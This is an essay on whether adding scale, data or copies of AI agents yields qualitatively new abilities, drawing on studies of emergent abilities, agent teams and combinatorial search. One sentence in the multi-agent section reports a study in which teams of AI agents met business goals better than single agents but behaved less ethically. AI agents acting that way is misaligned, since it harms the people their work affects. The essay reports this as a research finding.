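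One of their cases, the Word in Context test, bears directly on premise 3. In this test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and they proposed a new arrangement, a model that reads text in both directions. Their diagnosis was reasonable but wrong. Google later trained its PaLM models, which read in one direction like GPT-3, and performance on the test jumped between the 62-billion and the 540-billion-parameter versions.

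Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the model gets credit only if all five digits are right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability about p<sup>5</sup>. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 59%, which can look on a graph like a new ability suddenly appearing.

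They checked this by rescoring GPT-3's answers by the number of wrong digits, and the jump became a steady climb. When they added more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities depended on two harsh scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, in *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", which fits the Lego objection.

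*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied gentler scoring to MMLU and to C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain point, then improved.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think both camps missed the role of chance. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size, differing only in their random starting point and the order of their training examples, split into a group that had learned to add longer numbers and a group that hadn't. The split remained under continuous scoring, so it wasn't an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. The share of networks that succeeded changed gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one network per size sees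 a sudden jump at the size where a network first happens to succeed.

The networks also needed more than one layer to manage the longer sums, however wide the researchers made that layer. This is a small, clean example of what the Lego objection describes, because adding components to a single layer never worked, but stacking them in more layers did.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a network when it suddenly gains an ability. They looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In one task, the model had to detect a repeating sequence and continue it. They tested ten models at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller ones never learned the task, but all ten did at 160 million parameters, as did all ten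 at 410 million. In each successful model, the ability appeared abruptly, when a few heads shifted from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the relevant earlier tokens. The researchers then took a copy of the model from just before this jump and forced up to 16 of its heads to use the attention patterns they had just after it. On the tasks they tried, this recovered most of the missing ability.

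Gradient descent produced this new arrangement without anyone designing it, and larger models reached it earlier and more reliably. This is about as direct as evidence against premise 2 can be, though it comes from small models and simple tasks. The same paper also contains evidence for the other side. On an artificial task with long inputs, a transformer failed to learn until the researchers nudged its attention towards the right pattern, and then it learned immediately. The network could hold the solution all along, but training did not find it without help. On another artificial task, a different architecture was about ten times better at learning the pattern.

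### How small gains add up

The arithmetic behind Schaeffer's reply counts against the Lego objection, even though the reply seems to support it because smooth improvement sounds like more of the same. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability p finishes the task with probability p<sup>20</sup>. The table also includes a 200-step task and the length of task that the model would finish half the time.

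| Accuracy per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 in 10<sup>20</sup> | about 3 steps |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 in 28,500 | about 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 13% | about 69 steps |

On the 20-step task, the weakest model has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. If someone can check the final result, the best model's only advantage is that it needs fewer attempts, which is not a qualitative leap by the working definition. On the 200-step task, the best model needs about seven or eight attempts, while no feasible number would help the weakest. A steady rise in accuracy, without any sudden jump, has therefore produced a qualitative leap.

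The result holds only if nobody can check the steps one by one. If someone can, the weakest model can repeat each step until it is right, and finish 200 steps in about 250 tries. This may be why it is hard to say in general whether a stronger model has a new kind of ability. The answer differs between tasks like programming, where tests catch many errors early, and tasks like planning a long experiment, where an early mistake may not show until the end.

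Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. They also tested how well the formula fits real models. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as more words came in, which needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, but the accuracy of even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 rounds. Larger models stayed accurate for many more rounds than smaller ones. Combining many answers from a smaller model did not give the same benefit, which is evidence against the view that size is only a substitute for more attempts.

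Real models also became less accurate as they went along, whereas the formula assumes constant accuracy. This was partly because having their own earlier mistakes in the input made new ones more likely.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

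On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and guided the approach. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

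The exam score is a weak test for a qualitative leap, because a short answer can be a lucky guess. The proof is a much better test, because it can be checked and mathematicians had been trying to find one for more than 160 years. GPT-3 could add four- and five-digit numbers with any success only at its full size of 175 billion parameters. I. J. Good would readily have called this a difference in kind, and it is hard to see how any number of GPT-3 copies could have closed the gap. But current models differ from GPT-3 in size, data and training method all at once, so it is unclear how much of the leap came from adding compute and data.

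### Scale or better methods

One of the new methods is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A model attempts a programming or mathematics problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in its successful attempts. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, though models still get most of their knowledge from pre-training on text.

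Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as either added resources or a new arrangement. It is a new training method that people invented, so it counts as a new arrangement. But it is also another way to turn compute into ability, and developers scaled it up as soon as it worked. It probably depends on earlier scaling too, because a model that never solves a problem by chance has no success to learn from.

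The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, tested whether data or model design explains more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Podcast). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of training text. They trained models from scratch on the combinations and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7.

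The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. The later collections drew on the whole web, and their makers used classifiers to select text that would improve a model. So even the data that developers add differs from the earlier data, and premise 1 fails again.

Patel and Han caution that their largest runs used only 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, nearly 60,000 times fewer than Chinchilla, and that small models may gain more from clean data because they have less capacity to waste. They also suspect that model research mattered mainly because it made huge training runs possible, since larger networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory. An experiment on small networks would miss almost all of that benefit. If the gains from data and model research multiplied, the total would be a factor of 44, but the study's joint estimate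 of 1.57 per year compounds to only about 15 over six years. The two gains seem to overlap more than Patel and Han suggest when they describe them as mostly independent.

Anson Ho reaches a similar view by a different argument in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post that gives Ho's own opinion, not the group's. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, so the gain did not come from added compute. Ho thinks that most progress of this kind might come from better data, and that a few design changes might explain much of the measured gain. Nobody has measured the rate of this progress well. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

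The design changes that mattered most seem to be those whose value grows with scale. In one experiment that Ho describes, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older type of network, for runs of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations. At thirty times that size, it needed 26 times less. A researcher who compared the two only on small runs would have underrated the better design. Scale and methods each make the other more valuable, as the growth of the human brain suggested for components and their arrangement, so the question "scale or methods?" is less clear than it sounds. Developers would have got much less than we have now if they had multiplied compute but kept the methods of 2019, or adopted every later method but kept the compute of 2019.

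This leaves premise 3 better supported than premises 1 and 2. Progress did use new arrangements that people, rather than gradient descent, came up with. But most were modest, and none required anyone to understand what intelligence is.

### The sceptics' best case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been making a version of the Lego objection since before ChatGPT. In March 2022 he argued in "Deep learning is hitting a wall" that predicting words is not comprehension, and that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, declared in February 2025 that pure scaling had failed. He wrote that companies were making mild improvements, but none had produced "a true quantum leap forward". He expected that the industry's new hope, letting models reason for longer before they answer, would probably not be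 enough.

Progress did not hit a wall in 2022, but Marcus's claim was about *pure* scaling, and the companies did not rely on that. His doubts about longer reasoning have also aged badly, at least for mathematics, where progress has since gone from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis. He also noted that the new reasoning systems were all demonstrated on mathematics and code, where developers can produce endless checked examples, and he doubted that the gains would carry over to open-ended work. That doubt has held up rather well. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says much the same about today's models.

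Skalse's post gathers arguments of this kind without endorsing them. In an especially useful one, a program stores all its training text in a table and looks up what usually comes next. With enough text and memory, it too would predict the next word as well as anything can. Its scaling curve would fall all the way to the limit, yet nobody could ever build a useful version. So a falling curve is not evidence that a model will reach human ability with resources anyone could obtain. I find no good answer to this in the scaling law itself, so the answer has to come from what the models turn out to do.

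Other arguments in Skalse's post have fared worse. Skalse noted that GPT-3 could play chess but could not solve a small maze described in words, and took this as a sign that the model had memorised many cases of chess rather than learned a general way to search for a solution. Skalse also asked why anyone would expect a system that predicts the words of research papers to do original research. Current models can write and run a program that solves such a maze, and they have done original research in mathematics. The post also reports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that thought needs a language-like structure that neural networks lack, so they should hit a limit at some point. If there is such a limit, it is further off than these examples suggested.

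The sceptics' strongest current argument is that scale alone will never give a model the ability to keep learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning. Once training ends, a model's parameters stay fixed, however large the model is. It can use the text in its context during a task, but nothing it works out there changes the model. A new employee, by contrast, becomes far more useful over six months at a company, largely through small corrections that nobody writes down.

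People also need much less experience than AI systems to learn a skill. Transformer gives the example of driving. A learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours for a licence, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that a lack of basic learning abilities holds current models back at work. He says GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

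This is a specific version of premise 3, in which the missing arrangement is a training method that keeps updating a model from a small amount of experience. It also includes a reason why more parameters would not provide such a method.

One reply is that scale has already produced a limited form of learning that doesn't change the parameters, since larger models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their context. With a long enough context and good notes, a model might retain much of what an employee would remember. The other is that developers can train the next version on records of what the last one did, which is slow but does change the parameters. Neither reply shows that a model can acquire the kind of skill an editor builds up over months.

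In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, the models got worse at the task as they repeated it, unlike people, who tend to improve. The models' mistakes led them to make more mistakes, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models that had learned to reason before answering did not have the problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The sceptics would have been right that scale could not fix this flaw, but that would not have meant a fix was far away.

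Experiments could test whether continual learning is a similar case. Patel suggests measuring how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. Researchers could run that test on models that share a design and differ only in size. If the playing time they need falls steadily as the models grow, scale is supplying at least some of the missing ability. If it barely changes over a thousandfold increase in compute, that result will support premise 3 much better than the analogy with bricks does.

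## Adding more copies: teams of AI agents

The Lego objection looks strongest when the added component is another copy of the same agent. A copy has the same parameters, knowledge and blind spots as the original, whereas training a bigger network produces new parameter values and sometimes new abilities. If a thousand copies can do something that one can't, the difference has to come from how many attempts they make, how they divide the work or what information they exchange.

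The working definition of a qualitative leap already lets the earlier system use as many copies as its budget allows, so it can't show whether the copies themselves add anything. To test that, a tester has to compare a team with a single agent that has the same total compute and a long but practical deadline.

### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use copies is to give them all the same problem and keep any correct answer, which researchers call repeated sampling. It can help because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies rarely produce the same attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

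1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each agent independently has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but a thousand agents have a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 4,600 agents have a 99% chance. If p = 0, the chance is zero for any number of agents. The Lego objection is that adding copies can raise the chance of success only if a single agent already has some chance of succeeding.

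In practice, p is rarely exactly zero, because a language model gives almost every possible next word at least a tiny probability. But on long tasks, p can be so small that no affordable number of copies would help, as with the weakest model on the 200-step task above. Running ten times as many copies only makes up for a p ten times lower.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each solve 0.1% of a large set of problems with one attempt at each. The first has a 0.1% chance on every problem, so a thousand attempts at each would solve 63% of them. The second always solves the same 0.1% of the problems and never solves the others, so more attempts don't raise its score. Real models fall somewhere in between, and their scores on single attempts don't show where.

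Then somebody has to recognise the correct answer. Picking one of the thousand answers at random brings the chance of being right back to 0.1%. A vote would do even worse here, because the most common answer would almost certainly be wrong. Voting works when most attempts are right. If 101 independent agents each have a 60% chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority chooses it about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites a case in which voting helped a team of five agents reach 89% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

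A checker that makes mistakes limits what more copies can achieve. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of being right, about ten wrong answers get through for each right one. An accepted answer is then right only about 9% of the time, whether there are a thousand attempts or a billion. Mathematics written in Lean largely avoids this problem, since a wrong proof doesn't pass. Many other kinds of work, such as choosing a research direction, have no comparable check.

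### Dividing the work

Copies can also split a job between them. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the limit on this in 1967, and *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies his law to AI agents. Suppose a job takes one agent one day, and a share f of the work can be split up while the rest has to happen in sequence. With n agents, the sequential part still takes 1 − f of a day, and the rest takes f/n. The team is therefore faster than one agent by a factor of

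1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

As n grows, f/n shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). If 90% of a job can be split, no number of agents will finish it more than ten times faster.

| Share of the job that can be split | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

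The law can overestimate how much a team gains from more agents, because it assumes that they spend no time explaining things to one another or waiting for a shared machine. It can also underestimate the gain, because it holds the job fixed. A larger team can take on a larger job, and more of that job may be divisible. Epoch AI also points out that advances in technology can raise the limit on how well researchers work in parallel.

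Research is harder to divide than Amdahl's formula suggests, because the sequential steps aren't all in one block. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, where no agent can start a step before the team has finished the earlier steps it builds on. Whenever a working agent runs out of steps it can do, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step. Chai scores each run by the share of steps the team finishes and by the highest value among the finished steps. A team can do well on the first score and poorly on the second. A hundred agents could finish a hundred minor variations of a recipe in the time one agent takes to finish one, but if the best recipe requires twenty improvements that each depend on the one before, even a huge team has to make them in order.

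The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of this loss. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used half as many as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that pattern continued, using a thousand times as many agents would help as much as giving one agent 27 to 125 times as many tokens. Economists see the same loss in human research and call it "stepping on toes".

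On these figures, a swarm gets a result sooner but costs more than running one agent for longer, so it is only worthwhile when time is short. That fits the Lego objection well. But Ord's curve, unlike Amdahl's, has no ceiling, and Ord had hoped the returns to extra agents would be lower, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

### Naam's argument and the case for groups

The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about the same returns in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). Many models of recursive self-improvement assume that more agents working in parallel will produce much more progress. Naam, who had already argued that recursive self-improvement is probably too weak to run away, compares those assumptions with experiments on real teams. He concludes that extra agents solve many problems faster but add much less intelligence, by which he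 means the ability to solve harder problems. The gains in intelligence shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

Naam scales the curves so that each gains one unit between one agent and ten, then extends them to a hundred agents and to a billion. At a billion, the theoretical models are orders of magnitude above the experimental curves. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at splitting those problems up. He adds that how well they can be split may depend on the structure of machine learning problems themselves, in which case better teamwork would not help much.

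Naam says that he has less experimental data than he would like. The extension to a billion agents is the weakest part of his argument, because no curve is reliable that far out, even one that flattens. His conclusion is also milder than the Lego objection, since more copies still help when returns shrink. Copies would behave like Lego bricks only if the returns stopped completely. A billion copies of a better model would also start from a higher p, and the economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wonders how much shrinking returns matter while the underlying models are improving so steadily.

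By contrast, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that human-level AI may arrive as a society of agents that together can do more than any one model. They point out that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social. In describing its own research system, Anthropic likewise attributes the growing power of human societies to collective intelligence and coordination.

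A group might do what no member can, because its members can hold different information, keep different parts of a large project in view, and catch each other's mistakes. But the comparison with multicellular life also supports part of the Lego objection. An animal can see although none of its cells can, and a heap of the same cells in a dish can't see either, so the ability depends on how the cells fit together. Bratton and colleagues therefore don't dispute premise 3, that a new ability needs a new arrangement. Their argument requires premise 2 to be false, so that the arrangement can form among the agents.

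Groups can also organise themselves badly. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly reply to a similar essay in *Science*, contrasts the usual examples of collective intelligence with collective stupidity. Human history has plenty of both, so we can't infer from it which to expect from AI agents.

### What the comparisons found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* says it is still an open question when a team beats one strong model with tools. It defines a single agent as one model working in one continuous loop, even if it uses tools or criticises its own work, and a team as several agents that send one another messages. The distinction is useful because a single agent that rereads its own answer gets some of the benefits of working with another agent without the communication overhead.

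Huxiu's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026) summarises a large comparison in which teams of agents did 80.8% better than single agents on some tasks and 70% worse on others, depending on how the task was structured. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, a team was much less likely to help. Teams also amplified errors, by a factor of up to 17.2 when agents worked independently and about 4.4 when a central agent checked the work. The number of agents mattered less than whether they had separate and useful things to explore.

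That pattern helps explain a result from Anthropic, which compared Claude Opus 4 working alone with a team in which Opus 4 led several copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. On an internal test of research questions, the team did 90.2% better, and it was especially good at questions that require following several independent leads at once. The added agents were less capable than Opus 4, so the gain didn't require more capable models, though much of it may have come from using more compute. If Ord's estimates apply here, a single agent with the same number of tokens could have closed much of the gap, given more time.

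Larger teams can do worse than smaller ones. Thomson Reuters describes experiments in which two researchers, Pavlova and Tanaka, had between 4 and 128 agents play a game with a known right answer. Accuracy rose at first as the number of agents increased, then fell. The researchers had expected it to level off. "We didn't really think that it would go down", one of them said. Neither Amdahl's law nor Ord's curve predicts the fall, since in both of them adding an agent never reduces performance.

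The hidden profile task, from social psychology, shows one way a team can lose information. Every member of a group knows certain facts that point to the wrong choice, while only one or a few know the facts that point to the right one. Together they know enough to choose correctly, but they need those members to speak up and the others to listen. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) adapted the task for AI agents, which don't know that some of them have facts the others lack.

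Anthropic ran its own version with teams of four. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that teams from most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while one agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. The task is designed so that the shared evidence points away from the right answer, so these figures don't show how often real teams fail this way. They do show that the failure came from the teamwork, because the same models reasoned well from the evidence when they had all of it. Teams of Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and Azhar and Warren don't know why these teams did better.

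Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers a partial explanation for results like these. Agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, sending it clear instructions and getting back finished work. They do poorly when they must deal with one another as lasting peers, with separate goals and nobody in charge. The successful research team had a leader and assistants, while the four agents with the hidden facts had to persuade one another.

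Two further studies compare teams and single agents on practical work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested agents that serve users, which earlier work on scaling teams had left out. The study followed a plan published in advance and concluded that "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design". Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for teams. They set up an AI consultancy and an AI software company and gave them 12 tasks. The teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically, even though developers train each model to behave well. So a group of agents can have a property, in this case an undesirable one, that its members lack.

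### A very large proof

Laboratory tasks are small. The best evidence for teams comes from a project to formalise a known proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The project was far too big for one agent to finish quickly.

The theorem was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in a 129-page paper. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of Claude agents, with some direction from a researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced 13 million lines of Lean.

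Formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is close to an ideal task for many copies of an agent. The proof breaks down into thousands of smaller statements, many of which agents can prove at the same time. Lean checks every piece, so one agent can build on another's work without trusting it. Mathematicians had also already found the main ideas. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been leading his own multi-year effort to formalise the theorem, notes that Claude followed a 1995 exposition of the proof. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares parts of the code with the original papers and finds the same broad strategy, though some intermediate results are narrower than the published ones or use different definitions.

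*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents using a newer model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. That is 28,700 agent-hours, so as a rough estimate, one agent working at the same pace without a break would have needed a little over three years. It might have needed less, because it would not have duplicated other agents' work or waited for them. Three years is a long time, but mathematicians had been discussing the project for twenty. If a single agent could keep track of the whole proof for that long, which nobody has shown, then the copies saved time but did not add a new ability.

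OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is a better candidate for something new. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, and there was no existing proof to translate. Smith notes that many people attribute OpenAI's solution to a large swarm of agents. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In comments collected in the discussion thread *anaguma's Shortform*, Buckmaster worried that OpenAI might have trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. Even if it hadn't, we would need to see a single copy of the same model try the problem with a similar number of tokens to know what the swarm contributed.

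### Who organises the team

Having more agents was not enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Martin reports that Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. It keeps a shared graph that connects each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent can split a statement into parts, and any other agent can look up which unproved parts are ready to work on. Each proof has its own file, so agents don't overwrite one another's work.

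So far, the results are what a Lego objector would predict, since the agents failed until people arranged how they worked together. The run with 1,000 agents fits the objection less well, because those agents had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to steer them. They had ordinary programming tools, a shared code repository and a database with no set purpose, which they used to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The experimenters appointed one agent as lead and 999 as helpers, but otherwise left them to organise themselves. The agents used a third as many output tokens as the original team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

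The agents still had a lot of help. They received a list of what to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved. The list provided a good part of the arrangement. The model was also newer, so the ninefold saving in time doesn't measure the value of extra copies. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, so the experimenters eventually gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

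Ethan Mollick, who studies and teaches management, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that he had expected people to spend years working out how to organise agents, much as they do when they build a company. He now thinks he was wrong, and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". The thousand-agent proof supports him up to a point, and so does the jump from 36% at best to about 85% on the hidden profile task, which came from changing the model rather than improving the rules for discussion. If better models also work together better, premise 2 is doubtful for teams as well as for single networks. An extra copy adds no new skill to the group, but the model being copied can already have the skill of working together.

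## Where a new arrangement can come from

Lego bricks do not arrange themselves, so premise 2 is true of the toy. But the builder does not have to understand the engine beforehand, and could instead try one arrangement after another and keep whatever works. How well this search works depends on the number of possible arrangements, which mathematicians have counted for real Lego.

### Counting Lego buildings

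*On the entropy of LEGO* (Durhuus and Eilers, 2005) considers the standard brick, which has eight studs in two rows of four. One brick can sit on another in 21 positions if both point the same way and in 25 if they are at right angles, which makes 46 in total. Two of these look the same after a half-turn. The other 44 form 22 pairs, each showing the same building from opposite sides, so two bricks of one colour fit together in 24 ways.

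In a tower with one brick on each level, each brick after the first can be placed in 46 ways. The same correction for half-turns gives (46<sup>5</sup> + 2<sup>5</sup>)/2 = 102,981,504 towers of six bricks. In 1974 the Lego company calculated 102,981,500, and for decades books repeated this as the number of ways to combine six bricks. The figure was four too low even for towers, and it left out every building with two or more bricks on the same level, which computers have since counted.

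| Height of a six-brick building | Number of buildings |
|---|---|
| 2 levels | 7,946,227 |
| 3 levels | 162,216,127 |
| 4 levels | 359,949,655 |
| 5 levels | 282,010,252 |
| 6 levels | 102,981,504 |
| All heights | 915,103,765 |

Durhuus and Eilers proved that in the long run each extra brick multiplies the number of possible buildings by between 78 and 192, and guessed that the factor is close to 100. Eilers (2026), in *Efficient counting of 2 x 4 LEGO brick buildings*, found that eleven bricks fit together in 8,364,925,094,730,088,313 ways. The average factor from six bricks to eleven is about 98, so the guess looks good so far.

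Suppose a computer could build and test a billion Lego buildings per second without repeating one. It would get through all the six-brick buildings in about a second, but the eleven-brick buildings would take 265 years, and the twenty-brick buildings about 20 billion times the age of the universe. A computer a hundred times faster could get through buildings with one more brick in the same time. So the Lego objector is right that extra resources achieve almost nothing when the search is blind.

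Eilers counted some 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> buildings without examining each one, by computing a sum over about a billion diagrams that show which bricks must overlap. An earlier programmer had needed 19 months on one or two laptops to count the ten-brick buildings, and the new method does it on one laptop in 39 hours. Eilers credits language models, mainly Claude, with substantial help in improving the algorithm. Counting buildings is easier than finding a good one, but a search for a good one can also exploit structure.

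### Credit for being partly right

A padlock with twenty dials, each with ten digits, has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. If it gives no sign until every dial is right, a thief has to guess blindly. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can set them one at a time and needs at most 200 tries. Both locks have the same number of combinations, but the second shows when a guess is partly right.

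Selection relies on this kind of credit. It makes variants of what already exists, tests them, keeps the better ones and repeats the process from there. The number of possible arrangements then matters much less than the number of steps and how many tries each step takes. Gradient descent refines this idea by calculating helpful changes instead of trying changes at random.

### What evolution paid

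Evolution is the clearest case of a new arrangement arising without a designer. Copying errors produce variants, and the ones that help organisms survive and reproduce spread through inheritance. Charles Darwin's best-known example was the eye. A patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal tell light from dark. If the patch lies in a shallow pit, the animal can also tell where the light comes from. A deeper pit with a narrow opening forms a blurred image, and a lens sharpens it. Living animals have eyes at each of these stages, and all of them are useful.

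Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, and for most of that time it consisted only of single cells. Microbiologists estimate that around 10<sup>30</sup> new microbial cells form each year, which makes more than 10<sup>39</sup> over the history of life. If each cell had been a guess at a Lego building, there would have been enough guesses to cover every building of 21 bricks but not every building of 22. That is far too few for blind search to find the genome of an ordinary bacterium, which has millions of letters. Selection, more than the number of trials, must therefore explain how such genomes arose.

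We can infer little from these figures about how much work a deliberate search for intelligence would take. Mutations are random, each test takes a lifetime and depends heavily on luck, and the process was not directed at intelligence, which suggests that a directed search could take much less work. But as far as we know, evolution has only once produced a species that builds computers. We could not be asking the question on a planet where evolution had failed to do so, so success within even 10<sup>39</sup> trials might have been lucky.

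### Pieces that are worth gluing together

Evolution also reuses what it has already made. Every animal is made of cells, and no lineage had to evolve the cell again before it could evolve wings. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) models this kind of reuse and explains it with a Lego game.

Three children, Eve, Frank and Grace, each want to make as many toys as possible from a random scoop of pieces. Eve has ordinary bricks. Frank has glued together pieces that often go together, such as wheels and axles. Grace has glued those too, along with pieces that only occasionally belong to the same toy, such as baseplates and doors. All three scoop up the same number of pieces, counting each glued module as one piece. Frank makes the most toys and Grace the fewest, because many of her modules belong to toys she can't complete.

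In the model, a technology is a set of distinct components, and a fixed list determines which sets work. If an inventor holds a random share x of all kinds of component, the chance of holding k particular ones is roughly x<sup>k</sup>, while the chance of holding a single module made from them is roughly x. With a tenth of all components, an inventor has about a one in a thousand chance of holding three particular ones, but a one in ten chance of holding a module that combines them. However, each new module adds to the number of kinds, so a random draw is less likely to include any other given component. Gluing components into a module helps when enough technologies use the module to outweigh that loss.

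Fink and Teimouri give a small example using the letters a, b, c and d. These letters make ten English words, ignoring order and repetition. Someone who draws one letter at random can make 0.25 words on average. If "ad" becomes a piece of its own, the average rises to 0.8. With two draws, the average rises from 1.33 to 2.1, but with three it falls from 4.25 to 4. The "ad" module helps most when someone can hold only a few pieces.

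Fink and Teimouri then applied the test to real data. Among combinations of up to five components, gluing helped for 3.4% of letter combinations in English words and only 0.015% of ingredient combinations in recipes. They conclude that helpful modules are rare, though the share was 44% for drugs used in combination therapies. In all three fields, about 97% to 99% of the helpful modules were complete technologies, such as whole words, rather than fragments. When they glued the best available pair and repeated this 20 times, sometimes building on earlier pairs, the number of technologies an inventor could expect to make rose 2- to 28-fold.

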